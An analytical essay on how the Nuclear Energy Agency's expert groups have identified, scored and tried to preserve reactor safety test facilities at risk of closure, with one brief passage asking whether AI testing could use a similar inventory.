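# The Nuclear Energy Agency's reviews of safety test facilities at risk of closure, and the case for a similar inventory in AI testing

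## Why reactor safety depends on a few test facilities

In reactor safety test facilities, researchers reproduce part of a nuclear accident, at reduced scale or on small samples of fuel, and measure what happens. Regulators need these facilities because they have to judge accidents that nobody can stage in a working power plant, such as a broken coolant pipe, a total loss of electric power, or a core that melts and drops onto the concrete below. They judge these accidents mostly with computer models, and they trust the models because of experiments. Many of those experiments are done on a few large, expensive rigs, some of which have no substitute anywhere.

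Member governments of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and a few other countries cooperate on nuclear safety, science and policy through the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA). Since 1992, the NEA has asked groups of senior researchers to review the test facilities that reactor safety depends on, identify those that may close, and recommend ways to keep the important ones open.

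### Checking a computer model against experiments

Much of the work concerns thermal-hydraulics, the study of how water, steam and heat move through a reactor and its cooling circuits. Engineers identified the loss-of-coolant accident, in which a break drains the water that cools the core, as a dominant danger in water-cooled reactors. The NEA's *Nuclear Safety Research Support Facilities for Existing and Advanced Reactors* (2021) recounts that engineers could rarely test this accident at full size, so they wrote simulation programs, called codes.

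Code validation means checking such a program against measurements. Experimenters build a scaled model of the cooling system with electrical heaters in place of nuclear fuel, open a valve to imitate the break, and record temperatures, pressures and water levels as the rig empties. Analysts then model the rig (not the reactor) in the code, simulate the same accident and compare the results with the measurements. They do this for many tests before they rely on the code for a full-sized plant.

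Some tests isolate a single process. At the RBHT facility in the United States, researchers heat a bundle of 49 full-length rods and flood it, using a dense array of thermocouples to track the line where the hot metal becomes wet again. Other tests, called integral tests, reproduce a whole accident in a model of the whole system. Analysts need both, because in an integral test it can be hard to tell which part of a calculation went wrong. The 2021 NEA group gives the example of the pressure that water loses wherever a pipe bends, narrows or branches, which affects every accident sequence. If analysts get these losses wrong, the calculation won't match the measurement, and they may blame and rewrite a different part of the code that was correct.

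A single rig is not enough, because any scaled model distorts something. Natural circulation, the flow that continues without pumps because hot water rises and cool water sinks, depends on the difference in height between the core and the steam generators, so experimenters prefer full-height rigs for studying it. But affordable full-height rigs are usually narrow, which makes them poorly suited to studying how water mixes sideways. Experimenters therefore repeat the same simulated accident in rigs of different design and size. The Korean facility ATLAS has run two of these counterpart tests with Japan's ROSA project.

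The summary report of the NEA's 2001 review, *Nuclear Safety Research in OECD Countries*, explains that validation follows a matrix of phenomena, operating ranges and scales that no single facility can cover. According to the report, each of the large thermal-hydraulic rigs had at least one important feature that the others lacked. The report also distinguishes a *facility*, a semi-permanent installation generally larger than a laboratory bench, from a *capability*, the ability to do a given task, which takes expertise as well as access to specialised equipment. A country can lose a capability when the team leaves, even if the facility remains.

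Better software has so far mostly increased the demand for experiments. The 2021 NEA group considered the existing data a sound basis for traditional system codes, which treat a reactor roughly as a network of pipes and volumes, but insufficient for computational fluid dynamics, which divides the water into many small cells and calculates the flow in each. Checking such a detailed calculation requires measurements at many more points, and many existing rigs have too few instruments. Plant operators also add to the demand when they raise the power of an old reactor, because this reduces the margin between normal operation and damage, and regulators then want to know the margin more precisely.

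Regulators also want some evidence that does not come from the company applying for a licence. The NEA's *Strategic Roadmap for Nuclear Reactor Safety Research* (2025) calls this confirmatory research and expects it to matter more as countries build more reactors. This research needs facilities that somebody other than the applicant can use.

Some rigs may not be worth keeping. The large programmes of the 1970s to 1990s confirmed the safety of the reactors then running, and the 2021 group accepted that some of the work was no longer needed afterwards. The case for keeping a rig depends on which open questions it can help answer, and these differ from rig to rig.

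### What the installations do

PKL, a thermal-hydraulic test facility in Germany, was a 1:145 scale model of a pressurised water reactor with four coolant loops. Much of its work concerned boron, which these reactors carry dissolved in their cooling water to absorb neutrons and help limit the chain reaction. In some accidents, steam condenses into water that contains almost no boron, and if enough of this water reached the core at once, the reaction could start again. Experimenters at PKL studied this problem in small-break accidents and in reactors already shut down, and tested countermeasures. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, they turned to long power failures and to whether temperature readings at the top of the core would reveal severe overheating. By 2021, the reviewers counted boron dilution among the issues that research had largely resolved. PKL has since closed, and the NEA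 (2026) regards the closure as a loss of both expertise and experimental capacity.

The containment is the leak-tight structure around a reactor and the last barrier between an accident and the outside world. When a core overheats, its metal cladding reacts with steam and produces hydrogen, which may burn or explode depending on where it gathers. At MISTRA, in France, researchers release helium into a vessel with several compartments and measure in three dimensions how it spreads. Helium is light like hydrogen but does not burn. At THAI, in Germany, researchers use hydrogen itself and can ignite it. They can also track the fine airborne particles that would carry radioactive material. The NEA's *Nuclear Safety Research in OECD Countries* (2007) recommends keeping both vessels, MISTRA for its detailed measurements of mixing and THAI for combustion.

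Researchers use molten-core rigs to study severe accidents, in which the core is badly damaged or melts. In the MCCI experiments in the United States, they put molten core material on concrete, poured water over it, and measured how far the melt eroded the concrete downwards and whether the water could cool it. At KROTOS, in France, they drop melt into water to find out how violently the two react. The quantity and composition of the melt both matter. The 2007 NEA group named large scale and realistic reactor materials as the important features of such rigs, and both make the work expensive.

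Researchers need test reactors to study how real fuel behaves under radiation, because electrical heaters cannot show this. CABRI, a small reactor in France, runs steadily at up to 25 megawatts but can also release a very short pulse that peaks at 20 gigawatts, about six times the heat output of a large power station's reactor. Researchers place a fuel rod in a loop of pressurised water at the centre of the reactor and fire the pulse to imitate the sudden ejection of a control rod. This shows whether the cladding fails, how the fuel breaks up and how fast heat passes into the water. The NEA roadmap lists only two other examples of such reactors, NSRR in Japan and TREAT in the United States. Other test reactors, such as BR-2 in Belgium, expose fuel and structural materials to a steady flow of neutrons for long periods so that researchers can see how they age.

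**Zero-power reactors** sustain a chain reaction at so low a power that the fuel hardly warms up, so experimenters can rearrange the core and measure the physics directly. If some of the coolant channels in a heavy-water reactor lose their water, the chain reaction may speed up before the control system stops it. Safety analysts need to know how much and how soon, and Canada's ZED-2, a zero-power reactor, is used partly to measure this.

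A hot cell is a heavily shielded room in which technicians handle highly radioactive objects by remote control. At Studsvik in Sweden and similar sites, they cut up and examine used fuel rods. They also heat sections of rod to simulate a loss of coolant and observe how the cladding swells and bursts and how much fuel escapes. The 2007 NEA group called hot cells essential but found them too numerous to monitor internationally, so it asked each country to monitor its own.

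These types of facility depend on one another. An accident test starts from the condition a fuel rod is in after years of normal service, so a pulse test in CABRI is most useful when the rod has already been in a power plant or a steady-state test reactor. Afterwards, someone has to open the rod in a hot cell. The 2001 group therefore asked for research reactors and the hot cells that serve them to stay available together.

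### Who carries out the reviews

The NEA dates from 1958 and has 34 member countries, including Russia, whose membership is suspended. Its Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations (CSNI) brings together senior safety experts from those countries and gives their governments technical advice. When the CSNI wants an overview of the field, it appoints a temporary senior expert group on safety research (SESAR). Each group has its own mandate.

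The members of the NEA's review groups come from institutions that do or use the research. For the 2001 review, Thomas King of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission chaired a group of fifteen people from ten countries. They worked for regulators, national laboratories or the technical bodies that advise regulators, and observers attended from Russia and the European Commission. The CSNI had limited membership to the countries with the widest and most advanced research programmes, for efficiency. The group for the 2021 review was a little broader, with eighteen members from fourteen countries.

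This arrangement means that the experts who judge a facility can also have a stake in it. PANDA, the Swiss containment rig that came first on the 2001 group's list of threatened thermal-hydraulic facilities, belongs to the Paul Scherrer Institute, where two of the group's fifteen members worked. This does not prove favouritism, and the 2007 group also preferred PANDA to PUMA, an American rig for the same type of reactor, citing scale, replacement cost and versatility. People who know a large facility well enough to judge it have often worked in it or with its data, and it is hard to see how a review of this kind could do without them.

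The groups also cannot order a laboratory to stay open. They report to the CSNI, which can then organise a joint project, in which several countries fund a research programme at the facility. The host country must first contribute substantially, and the 2007 and 2021 groups both stated that the CSNI does not intend to act as host. Both groups presented their conclusions as the participants' personal views, so experts can disagree with their employers, but governments commit to nothing by sending them. The CSNI's mandate for the latest group, the NEA's *Senior Expert Group on Safety Research*, was to write a concise report that senior managers could use when deciding on funding and cooperation agreements, and the groups' main power is to persuade those managers.

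### The reviews from 1992 to 2025

The CSNI set up the first group in 1992 to survey current research and judge future needs. A report followed in 1994, and another in 1996 on where countries agreed and why they would have to collaborate more. According to the foreword of the NEA's *Nuclear safety research in OECD countries* (1997), the committee's members had concluded in November 1995 that countries agreed on what safety research they needed but might not be able to sustain enough of it. Existing facilities were going out of service and their experienced teams were breaking up, while important new facilities attracted too little international support. The CSNI therefore asked a further group to look specifically at facilities and capabilities.

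That group reported in December 1997. It recommended that the CSNI act as the forum where countries identify facilities threatened with closure and start any international programme to support them, and this recommendation shaped what came later. The group also wanted the committee to take the lead in organising cooperative projects and to keep monitoring the situation with advice from a small panel of experts. Finally, it asked for a solution to the recurring problems caused by commercial secrecy and intellectual property rights.

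The CSNI responded by appointing the group that produced the 2001 NEA review and giving it a more practical task. The group was to make sure the CSNI acted in time to secure the facilities and programmes needed for safe nuclear electricity "now and in the future". Its members worked through about 97 technical areas and issues, named particular facilities and proposed particular projects. They concentrated on Western water-cooled reactors but also included facilities in Russia, some of which were large, comparatively cheap to use and unlike any elsewhere. They thought occasional snapshots were inadequate when the situation was changing so quickly, and their terms of reference called for a report every year. A standing CSNI group was to continue the work, but the next two full reviews came six and twenty years later.

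The NEA's 2007 review reported that about 35% of the facilities the 2001 group had listed in the specifically nuclear fields had shut. It widened the scope to include Russian-designed reactors, advanced water-cooled designs and high-temperature gas-cooled reactors. It also scored facilities numerically and listed, for each type of water-cooled reactor, critical facilities that the CSNI should monitor over the long term.

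The CSNI allowed two years for the 2021 review, but the report came out four years after the decision to commission it. The NEA group added sodium-cooled, molten-salt and small modular reactors to the review's scope. It also added cybersecurity, external hazards other than earthquakes, and spent-fuel pools, which the Fukushima accident had shown to be vulnerable. The group made direct recommendations on preserving experimental data, which had become urgent when Norway's Halden test reactor closed in 2018.

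The CSNI approved work on the NEA's 2025 roadmap in July 2023. The principal authors came mainly from regulators and national laboratories, with one from the reactor builder Framatome. They began with the research that present and future reactors will need and asked who should pay for it, instead of reviewing facilities one by one. They found a growing gap between those needs and the facilities left after recent closures, and concluded that so many reactor designs are in use or under development that no single country can afford to do the safety research for all of them.

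Governments that test advanced AI models also depend on scarce resources, such as computing power, secure environments for running models, and people who know how to test them. Would these governments benefit from a similar review, by experts who can identify what is scarce or at risk but cannot make anyone fund it?

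## How the reviews decide that a facility is essential

In the NEA's reviews, a facility is essential if researchers need it to answer a question that matters for safety and that neither existing knowledge nor another facility can answer. The reviews never state this definition in full, so it has to be inferred from the questions that the 2001 NEA group's members asked about each topic. The group wrote that it had used its own judgement, drawing on its members' experience of what information is needed to resolve a safety issue.

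This definition is stricter than the everyday meaning of "essential". A large, well-run and scientifically productive rig is not essential if another rig can do the same work or if the main question it studies has been answered. The definition also leaves out funding. The groups judged separately whether a facility was under threat, since an essential facility with secure funding does not need help to stay open.

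The word "open" needs a careful definition, because researchers can nearly always think of another experiment. The 2001 group came close to giving one when it discussed FARO, a large rig at Ispra in Italy for studying what happens when molten reactor material meets water. FARO's owner announced its closure while the group was still writing. The group considered that this left key safety issues unresolved, and explained in a note that the physics was still too uncertain for analysts either to rule out the mechanism as a threat, even a very unlikely one, or to calculate its effects accurately enough. By this standard, researchers can settle a question without understanding everything about it if they can either show that the event cannot threaten the plant or calculate its effects accurately enough.

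The reviews sometimes find that a capability is essential, rather than a particular facility. Radioactive iodine is among the more dangerous substances a damaged core can release, and the 2001 group found that several countries were cutting their research on it. Predicting where the iodine goes takes chemists, reactor physicists and aerosol scientists who have worked on the problem for years. The group thought this expertise was perhaps even more important than the rigs. It therefore recommended a centre of excellence to link specialists in different countries with the remaining programmes, instead of picking one installation to save.

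### Lists that describe, rank or call for action

The NEA has both listed facilities and decided which are essential, which is much harder. One of its expert groups built a database of research and test facilities, which grew to over 700 records, according to *Nuclear Facilities in OECD Countries* (2008). Facility owners checked the entries. The NEA's *Research and Test Facilities Required in Nuclear Science and Technology* (2009) reports that the database opened to the public in February 2008.

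This was a descriptive list that a scientist could use to find out what facilities existed and where. Owners are the right people to check such facts, but they are poorly placed to judge whether other countries could manage without their facility. The expert group addressed that question separately in the 2009 report, where it compared the existing facilities with research needs and tried to identify which facilities future work would require. The 2025 catalogue of the European User Facility Network is another list that describes facilities without ranking them.

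The 2007 NEA group ranked facilities by score, but a ranking doesn't require anyone to act. The 2001 group instead wrote its main recommendations as an action list, which names a facility, a step to take and somebody to take it. It addressed them to the CSNI and sorted them into immediate, near-term and longer-term actions. In the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Collective Statement on Major Nuclear Safety Research Facilities and Programmes at Risk* (2001), the committee then endorsed the idea of international projects to maintain expertise and facilities, and called practical steps urgent.

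The 2007 review contains tables of each facility's capabilities and costs, scores based on those tables, and recommendations to the CSNI that only partly follow the scores. A facility's inclusion in the tables therefore shows only that the group thought it relevant to some issue and expensive enough to consider.

### The 2001 template

The 2001 group filled in the same five-column template for each of its roughly 97 topics. In the column for future needs and challenges, members wrote down an unresolved or very uncertain phenomenon. They could take it from an earlier review, operating experience or industry plans, such as running fuel for longer. Because members started from the phenomenon, they listed a facility only if they could say what it was for.

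Next they ranked the safety significance of the question as High, Medium or Low. They could base this on deterministic analysis, which follows an assumed accident through to its consequences, or on probabilistic safety assessment, which estimates how likely different accidents are. They could also simply use their judgement.

Members entered yes or no in the next two columns. They first decided whether researchers already knew enough to resolve the issue. If not, they decided whether resolving it would require a facility or a research programme. This second step matters because some gaps in knowledge call instead for better calculations, or for companies to share data they already hold.

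In the last column, the group decided whether the CSNI needed to act. Here it applied two overriding criteria. There had to be a major short-term safety issue that was also relevant to future needs, and the facility or programme had to be under threat at the time. The group then screened the candidates against a longer set of criteria:

- **Risk importance:** the issue contributes to risk, by calculation or by expert judgement.
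- **Closure:** the international community agrees that the issue is still open.
- **Uniqueness to the nuclear industry:** no other major industry or research field has an interest in the facility.
- **Breadth:** the facility can serve different users and a range of conditions, at a suitable scale.
- **Responsibility:** it has a clear owner, who should ideally be committed to supporting an international programme there.
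- **Credibility:** its financial, quality and technical management meets modern standards.
- **Size:** the project is worth at least US$1 million, a cut-off that the group set to limit the number of projects.

These criteria mix two questions. Risk importance and closure concern whether safety research needs the facility, while most of the others concern whether an international committee could usefully help it. Uniqueness, for instance, is a way of guessing who else might pay. The group counted core-melt experiments, test reactors and hot cells as unique to the nuclear industry, but not instrumentation or basic work on computational fluid dynamics, which other industries also fund. So a facility with a "no" in the last column may still be important. It may be too cheap for an international project, or its owner may be able to keep it going alone.

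The group asked for no CSNI action on four issues in instruments and control systems, for a different reason each time. It considered the ageing of safety instruments highly significant and poorly understood, but thought member countries could run the necessary research programme themselves. It rated the performance of these instruments in an accident as equally significant, but judged that researchers already knew enough. Knowledge of how to make the instruments more reliable in general was incomplete, but the group rated the safety significance only as medium. For instruments that follow a severe accident, the group rated the significance as high, knowledge as insufficient and a programme as essential, but developing them did not take a large integrated programme.

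The group also drew up what it called minimum programme needs for each area, meaning the least research that countries together had to keep going. It saw these as a baseline that people could compare with the facilities still running to see what was about to be lost.

### Debris, melting cores and testing machines

The template led to action in the case of the MACE rig in the United States, which was later used for the MCCI experiments. The issue was whether water can cool a molten core that has fallen onto concrete (debris coolability). A crust may form on top and keep the water away from the melt below.

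The 2001 group found that existing facilities and programmes met most research needs concerning accidents outside the vessel. It asked for CSNI action on only two problems there: debris coolability, which MACE studied, and the reaction of molten fuel with water, which FARO had studied. The group judged that debris coolability was significant for safety and that work to resolve it was still in progress. MACE was a unique facility in danger of closing, but the group recommended only that the CSNI consider it for a joint project if the host country made a proposal.

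This choice has some outside support. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Interactions of Severe Accident Research and Regulatory Positions*, a survey of regulators and their technical advisory bodies, ranked the cooling of melt and debris outside the vessel as the highest priority for future severe-accident research. Some of these organisations also supplied members to the NEA groups, so the two judgements are not fully independent, but the regulators' view still matters because they have to use the answer. The CSNI then set up the MCCI project at Argonne National Laboratory to resolve the question (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2021).

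The 2001 group made no recommendations on core melt progression, the process in which an overheated core loses its shape and melts while still inside the vessel. For ordinary water-cooled reactors, it judged that researchers knew enough to deal with all the high-priority issues, and two facilities, QUENCH in Germany and PHEBUS in France, would continue to supply data for testing computer models. The group found that more information was required for Canadian heavy-water reactors, which have a different core, but their developer, AECL, had already set up programmes and facilities to obtain it.

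Such a verdict can go out of date when it relies on rigs that are still running. By 2007 both QUENCH and PHEBUS were at short-term risk of closure, and the next NEA group wanted to preserve them, though it did not conclude that its predecessors had misjudged the state of knowledge. It remained doubtful about QUENCH and made any long-term effort there depend on finding a programme that would produce useful new information.

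Materials testing, in which engineers pull, bend and crack metal samples to learn how reactor components age, is important for safety. But most of the machines exist in many member countries, so the 2001 NEA group saw no need for a central facility. It made a partial exception for rigs that can test very large specimens, because there were very few of them and engineers could not yet fully predict from small samples how a large structure would fail. If such a rig became too expensive for one country, the group wanted interested countries to consider running one together.

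The group found plenty of test machines, but usable data was scarcer. Countries and companies had collected a great deal of information on ageing, but it was scattered among them in different formats. A count of test machines alone would have missed this problem. The group asked for work to start immediately on a centre of excellence for materials ageing and on a study of an international data bank.

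### How the 2007 group scored facilities

The 2007 NEA group turned much of this reasoning into a calculation. The review covered only facilities that cost more than US$1 million a year to run or more than US$2 million to replace. The group listed the open issues in each technical area, rated each issue for safety relevance and state of knowledge, and then rated how much each facility could contribute to each issue.

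The reviews define the ratings in writing. Safety relevance is High if the issue bears directly on a critical function, such as shutting the reactor down or removing heat from the core, and Medium if research would mainly reduce uncertainty about a known problem. The state of knowledge is High if existing research programmes will provide all the information needed, Medium if more data would be useful but regulators can resolve the issue conservatively, by assuming the worse case and requiring a larger margin, and Low if nobody can resolve the issue without more information. A facility's importance is High if it can contribute directly to resolving the issue, Medium if it can help to reduce uncertainty, and Low if researchers can get the information in other ways.

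For safety relevance and facility importance, High counts as 1.0, Medium as 0.6 and Low as 0.3. The scale is reversed for the state of knowledge, so that poorly understood issues count for more. The group multiplied the three numbers for each issue and added up the results for each facility. For example, one issue for PANDA, the Swiss rig, is how well passive safety systems work. These systems cool the reactor by gravity or natural circulation instead of pumps. The issue's relevance is High, the state of knowledge is Medium and PANDA's importance is High, so it scores 1.0 × 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.6. The full calculation for thermal-hydraulics follows.

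| Issue | Safety relevance | State of knowledge | Importance of PANDA | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive safety systems | High (1.0) | Medium (0.6) | High (1.0) | 0.60 |
| Natural circulation of water and steam | High (1.0) | Medium (0.6) | Medium (0.6) | 0.36 |
| Layers of water at different temperatures | Low (0.3) | Medium (0.6) | High (1.0) | 0.18 |
| Repeated heating and cooling of pipes | Low (0.3) | Medium (0.6) | Medium (0.6) | 0.11 |
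| Accidents that begin during shutdown | High (1.0) | Medium (0.6) | High (1.0) | 0.60 |
| **Total** | | | | **1.85** |

The group printed this total as 1.9. It warned that scores can be compared only within one technical area, because some areas have more issues than others and a facility often gains points by covering more issues.

The formula leaves out uniqueness and cost, which the group considered afterwards along with versatility (whether researchers could reuse the facility for other issues or future plants with reasonable modifications). Only facilities with a high score and a medium or high replacement cost were candidates for CSNI action. These later considerations could lead the group to choose a facility over one with a higher score. Four thermal-hydraulic facilities were in short-term danger in 2007, and PKL in Germany had by far the highest score of the four, at 2.9. The group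 recommended no action on PKL because Japan's ROSA facility served the same type of reactor, had the same score and was not in danger. It recommended action on PANDA instead, because PANDA and the American rig PUMA were the only large facilities for whole-system tests of boiling-water reactors, and both were about to close.

Something similar happened with severe accidents. MISTRA, the French vessel for studying how hydrogen spreads, scored only 0.7, but the group wanted a joint project there. VULCANO, a French rig for molten-core experiments, was also at risk and scored higher, at 1.2, but the group only listed it for long-term monitoring. The group had concentrated on issues for which most of the relevant facilities were at risk, including hydrogen control. This is a reasonable way to choose, but it doesn't fit well with the group's statement that it had picked MISTRA partly for its high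 ranking.

One weakness of the formula is that it favours versatile facilities over specialised ones, because it adds up scores across issues. A facility that covers a single issue can score at most 1.0, even if the issue is vital and no other facility can address it. Canada's RD-14M reached 3.1 by covering six issues. MTF, also in Canada, scored 0.2, although it was the only facility the group listed for studying the flow of moderator water around the fuel channels in a heavy-water reactor.

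The formula also gives some credit for issues that hardly need more work. Sufficient knowledge was a reason to stop in the 2001 template, but in 2007 it still carried a weight of 0.3. PKL therefore gained 0.3 points for studying ruptured steam-generator tubes, even though the group expected existing programmes to provide enough information on that issue. The credit may make sense, since PKL could itself be running one of those programmes, but a high score does not always indicate a large gap in knowledge.

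When scores are close, the ranking also depends on the weights. PUMA's rows add up to 1.55 and PANDA's to 1.85, and the difference comes mainly from PANDA's three High ratings for importance. If the group had set Medium importance at 0.8 instead of 0.6, PUMA would have led by 2.06 to 2.00. The choice of 0.6 doesn't follow from any fact about reactors. The group had other reasons to prefer PANDA, including its scale, and presented the ranking as only one factor in its recommendations.

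The method clearly helped reveal gaps. Because the group started with issues, it could find those that had no suitable facility, which a catalogue of existing facilities cannot show. It found four, including the clogging of the strainers that filter cooling water after a pipe break. If debris blocks the strainers, the emergency pumps lose their supply. The group asked the CSNI's working groups to judge whether each gap called for a large new facility.

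### Needs first, and rigs kept for later

The CSNI adopted a formal response to the 2007 review in January 2008. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *CSNI Collective Statement on Support Facilities for Existing and Advanced Reactors* (2008) called the method an improvement on the one used in 2001, because the group had examined how well each facility suited particular safety questions as well as whether to maintain it. The committee summed up the approach as "needs come first". A facility facing closure could expect international support only if it could adequately address issues that needed the nuclear community's attention.

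The committee expected a facility's supporters to satisfy its potential users by adapting to what they wanted, combining different requests into one workable programme and producing data that people could apply to the safety issue. The 2007 group applied this principle to QUENCH. The facility was unique and at risk of closure, but the group also required a useful next experiment.

But the groups did not apply the principle strictly. Of the 14 thermal-hydraulic issues in the 2007 NEA review, the group rated only one as impossible to resolve without more information, and that one had Medium safety relevance. All five of PANDA's issues had a Medium state of knowledge, so by the group's own definitions regulators could have resolved them conservatively without another test. Two of the five nuclear fuel issues, by contrast, combined High safety relevance with a Low state of knowledge: how new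 fuel behaves in a loss-of-coolant accident and how it responds to swings in reactor power.

Yet the group called it essential to keep either PANDA or PUMA, so that researchers would still have a test facility for boiling-water reactors in which to investigate current or future problems. The 2001 NEA group had argued similarly for keeping PANDA, PKL and a third rig, SPES, to develop computer codes and train people. In the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency statement, the committee accepted that existing plants raised rather few new safety questions, but it also treated maintaining competence as a separate reason for supporting a unique facility.

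The reviews use "essential" in two senses. A facility may be needed to answer a known question, or as insurance against questions that nobody has asked yet. The argument for insurance is that an accident or a new reactor design can raise a question suddenly, while rebuilding a large rig and its team takes years and may never happen when budgets are tight. But the owner of almost any unusual rig can make the same argument, so a group that accepts it needs some other way to decide how many facilities to keep.

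The number of facilities considered essential depended largely on funding. According to the 2007 NEA group, its predecessors had wanted thermal-hydraulic facilities for each major reactor type in North America, Europe and Asia. The 2007 group thought this was no longer practical with the reduced funding for safety research, and lowered the target to at least one facility per reactor type worldwide. It gave no technical reason for thinking that one would now be enough. The 2001 group had already asked for a study of whether such a reduction was feasible.

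### What changed in 2021

The 2021 NEA group followed the same general approach but did not rank the issues by safety significance again, because it considered them very similar to those of the early 2010s. Readers were to assume that every listed issue had medium or high safety relevance and needed more research, unless the text said otherwise.

This saved work, and the 2007 scores had not settled the hardest choices anyway, but it made the reasoning harder to check. A reader of the 2007 review can recalculate PANDA's score and dispute one of its ratings, whereas the 2021 review gives only the issues, the facilities and the group's conclusions. The assumption also means that an issue of medium importance now counts as much as a major one.

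The group also named a replacement cost above EUR 5 million as an important consideration, together with uniqueness and operating cost. This threshold is higher than the US$2 million used in 2007, even after inflation. The cost thresholds are meant to reserve international effort for facilities that one country may be unable to afford, and have little to do with safety. They could lead reviewers to overlook cheap installations that would also be hard to replace. The 2021 group seems to have seen this risk, since it also asked the CSNI to keep paying attention to smaller unique facilities.

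The most interesting test of the definition in 2021 was GALAXIE, a group of fire-testing installations run by the French radiation protection and nuclear safety institute, IRSN. In one, DIVA, researchers burn oil, cables or electrical cabinets in five rooms joined by a ventilation network and measure how heat and smoke travel between rooms. Another, PLUTON, is a single room of 400 cubic metres for fires of up to 5 megawatts. Smaller rigs at the same site test cable trays and gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle radioactive material through built-in gloves.

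Fire is a hazard everywhere, which counted against rescuing fire research facilities under the 2001 criteria. The 2001 NEA group accepted that some fire research would continue to need a facility, but expected demand from other industries to sustain the facilities and expertise. The 2021 NEA group applied the same reasoning to the shaking tables and wave basins that simulate earthquakes and floods. Many industries use these facilities, and the group thought a nuclear-sector initiative would not be an effective way to maintain them.

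The 2021 group made an exception for fire and listed GALAXIE as at risk in the near term. It argued that some fires are specific to nuclear sites, such as fires in gloveboxes or fires that spread through the ventilation of closed rooms. It also valued having small, medium and large rigs in one place. Other fire laboratories existed, but the group considered GALAXIE ideal for studying these fires.

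The exception makes sense if the uniqueness criterion is meant to predict who else will pay. Many industries will pay to study burning cables in general, but few have a reason to study how a glovebox fire carries radioactive particles through ventilation ducts. On this view, a group should apply the criterion to the particular question and rig rather than to a whole field of research. The 2001 group had in effect done this once before, with shaking tables. It noted that ordinary ones were common, but that only one in the world, at Tadotsu in Japan, could carry around a thousand tons, and that this one was used only for nuclear equipment. The group thought it imperative to keep the ability to test at that size.

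The case for GALAXIE still has two weaknesses. In the chapter on fire, the 2021 group wrote that nuclear plants don't need special facilities because of the generic nature of fire, and it did not reconcile this with its recommendation. The group also counted the experience gained from three phases of PRISME, an NEA joint project at GALAXIE, in the facility's favour. That experience is valuable, but facilities that have never had international support cannot offer it, so the argument tends to favour facilities that have already been supported.

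### Members with a stake in the result

The people filling in the templates may not have been neutral. PANDA's owner was one of several interested organisations with members in the 2001 group. The NEA membership list includes two people from AECL, two from Japan's atomic energy research institute JAERI, and one from the Belgian nuclear research centre at Mol. All three ran facilities that the group wanted to maintain or monitor.

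This could matter even if everyone were honest, because specialists who have spent years on a problem are likely to see what remains unknown about it. The template depended on their judgment of whether knowledge was sufficient and whether a facility was needed to improve it. Explicit criteria require members to state these judgments but don't ensure that they are impartial.

The group relies on its procedure to justify its recommendations. It published the criteria, and its full report contains the completed templates, so an outsider can find and challenge the answer that led to a recommendation. Individual experts wrote the chapters, but the whole group had to agree on the recommendations, and did so without a minority report. In 2000 the group sent the final draft to other NEA groups, companies, laboratories and government agencies for comment.

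Consensus makes it hard for one member to push a weak facility past the others, but it offers less protection if members go easy on one another's facilities or all believe that safety research deserves more money. Comments from industry are probably a better check, because the group hoped that companies, among others, would help to pay.

The results do not look like simple favouritism. The group recommended MACE although it had no member from Argonne. It also recommended PKL, although its German member worked for GRS, a technical safety organisation, rather than for the company that operated the rig. Two AECL employees were present, but the group found that Canada's own programmes were already dealing with melting in heavy-water reactors and asked for no international help. The group put JAERI's large thermal-hydraulic rig on the list for monitoring because it did not consider the rig at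 risk. These few cases cannot rule out a milder bias, especially in how readily members judged a question to be open.

A better remedy would be to let the users of research decide which questions matter. The CSNI moved some way towards this in 2008, when it said in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency statement that it expected closer contact with the NEA's committee of nuclear regulators to help keep the safety questions focused and relevant to regulators' work. The reviews later disclosed less about their members. The 2021 NEA report lists the group's members by name and country but not by employer, so readers must look up each person to find out whether any of them worked for the owner of PANDA or GALAXIE.

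## Why facilities come under threat and how the reviews label the risk

The NEA's reports mention six main reasons why even an essential facility may close: smaller government research budgets, competition in electricity markets, programmes that end with no successor, the cost of refurbishing old reactors, national policy, and the loss of experienced teams. Several often act together, but they differ in how much an international project can help. Such a project can keep a rig running between programmes, but it can do little about a reactor that needs rebuilding or a government that has decided to stop.

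### Less public money and more competition

In a 2001 OECD Nuclear Energy Agency statement, the CSNI reported that several member countries had recently cut their national safety research. They were relying more on private companies and on cooperation with other countries, and the committee warned that industry might not have made up the difference. The committee was concerned about regulators as well as test facilities, because some government agencies might find it very difficult, or even impossible, to keep enough expertise to form their own position on a safety question.

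The size of the cuts is hard to judge because the 2001 NEA group and the foreword to the 1997 NEA report describe them only in general terms, without national totals. The 2001 group did give figures for one new laboratory, a simulated control room at Halden in Norway for studying how operators behave. The initial investment was close to US$3 million and the running costs were about US$2 million a year, more than half of which would go on research staff salaries. A funder could hardly make deep cuts to a laboratory like this without losing staff, although large rigs may spend a smaller share on salaries.

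European funding was also becoming less certain. The European Community had supported many projects on severe accidents, but its next research programme gave the subject less emphasis. The 2001 group saw a risk that more facilities would soon close for lack of funds.

Deregulation, the opening of electricity markets to competition, probably reduced the money for research while adding to the need for it. The group wrote that generating companies were reconsidering every part of their operations under commercial pressure. Reactor builders expected few new orders and had moved into services and upgrades, so they no longer wanted the same research. Plant owners tried to earn more from existing reactors by running them at higher power, leaving fuel in for longer and extending the reactors' working lives. Each of these changes raised new questions about safety margins.

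According to the 2025 NEA roadmap, more than 30 countries have since pledged to triple nuclear capacity, but nobody has settled how to pay for safety research in the long term. Designers of new reactors have concentrated on proving that their concepts work, often without matching investment in wider safety research. Specialised facilities also tend to cost more than a single designer can afford, so the roadmap calls for public money.

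### Programmes that end and reactors that grow old

Many test facilities depend on programmes with a fixed end date. The programmes at two thermal-hydraulic facilities, BETHSY and MARVIKEN, ended while the 2001 NEA group was writing its review. The group expected most of the remaining programmes to finish within two to five years, and thought lack of money would then threaten the facilities.

Twenty years later the pattern was much the same. PKL had funding until September 2020, PANDA had a project until 2021, and QUENCH was due to operate until 2022. The 2021 NEA group wrote that QUENCH would stay at short-term risk unless a new project went ahead. PANDA was listed as threatened in all three main reviews and was still running in 2021. For a rig like this, the warning reflects the date of the next funding decision more than the condition of the equipment. But such warnings can still come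 true. The 2025 NEA roadmap described PKL as about to reach its end, and PKL has since closed. In 2026 the NEA published a strategic plan for a shared framework for thermal-hydraulic experiments.

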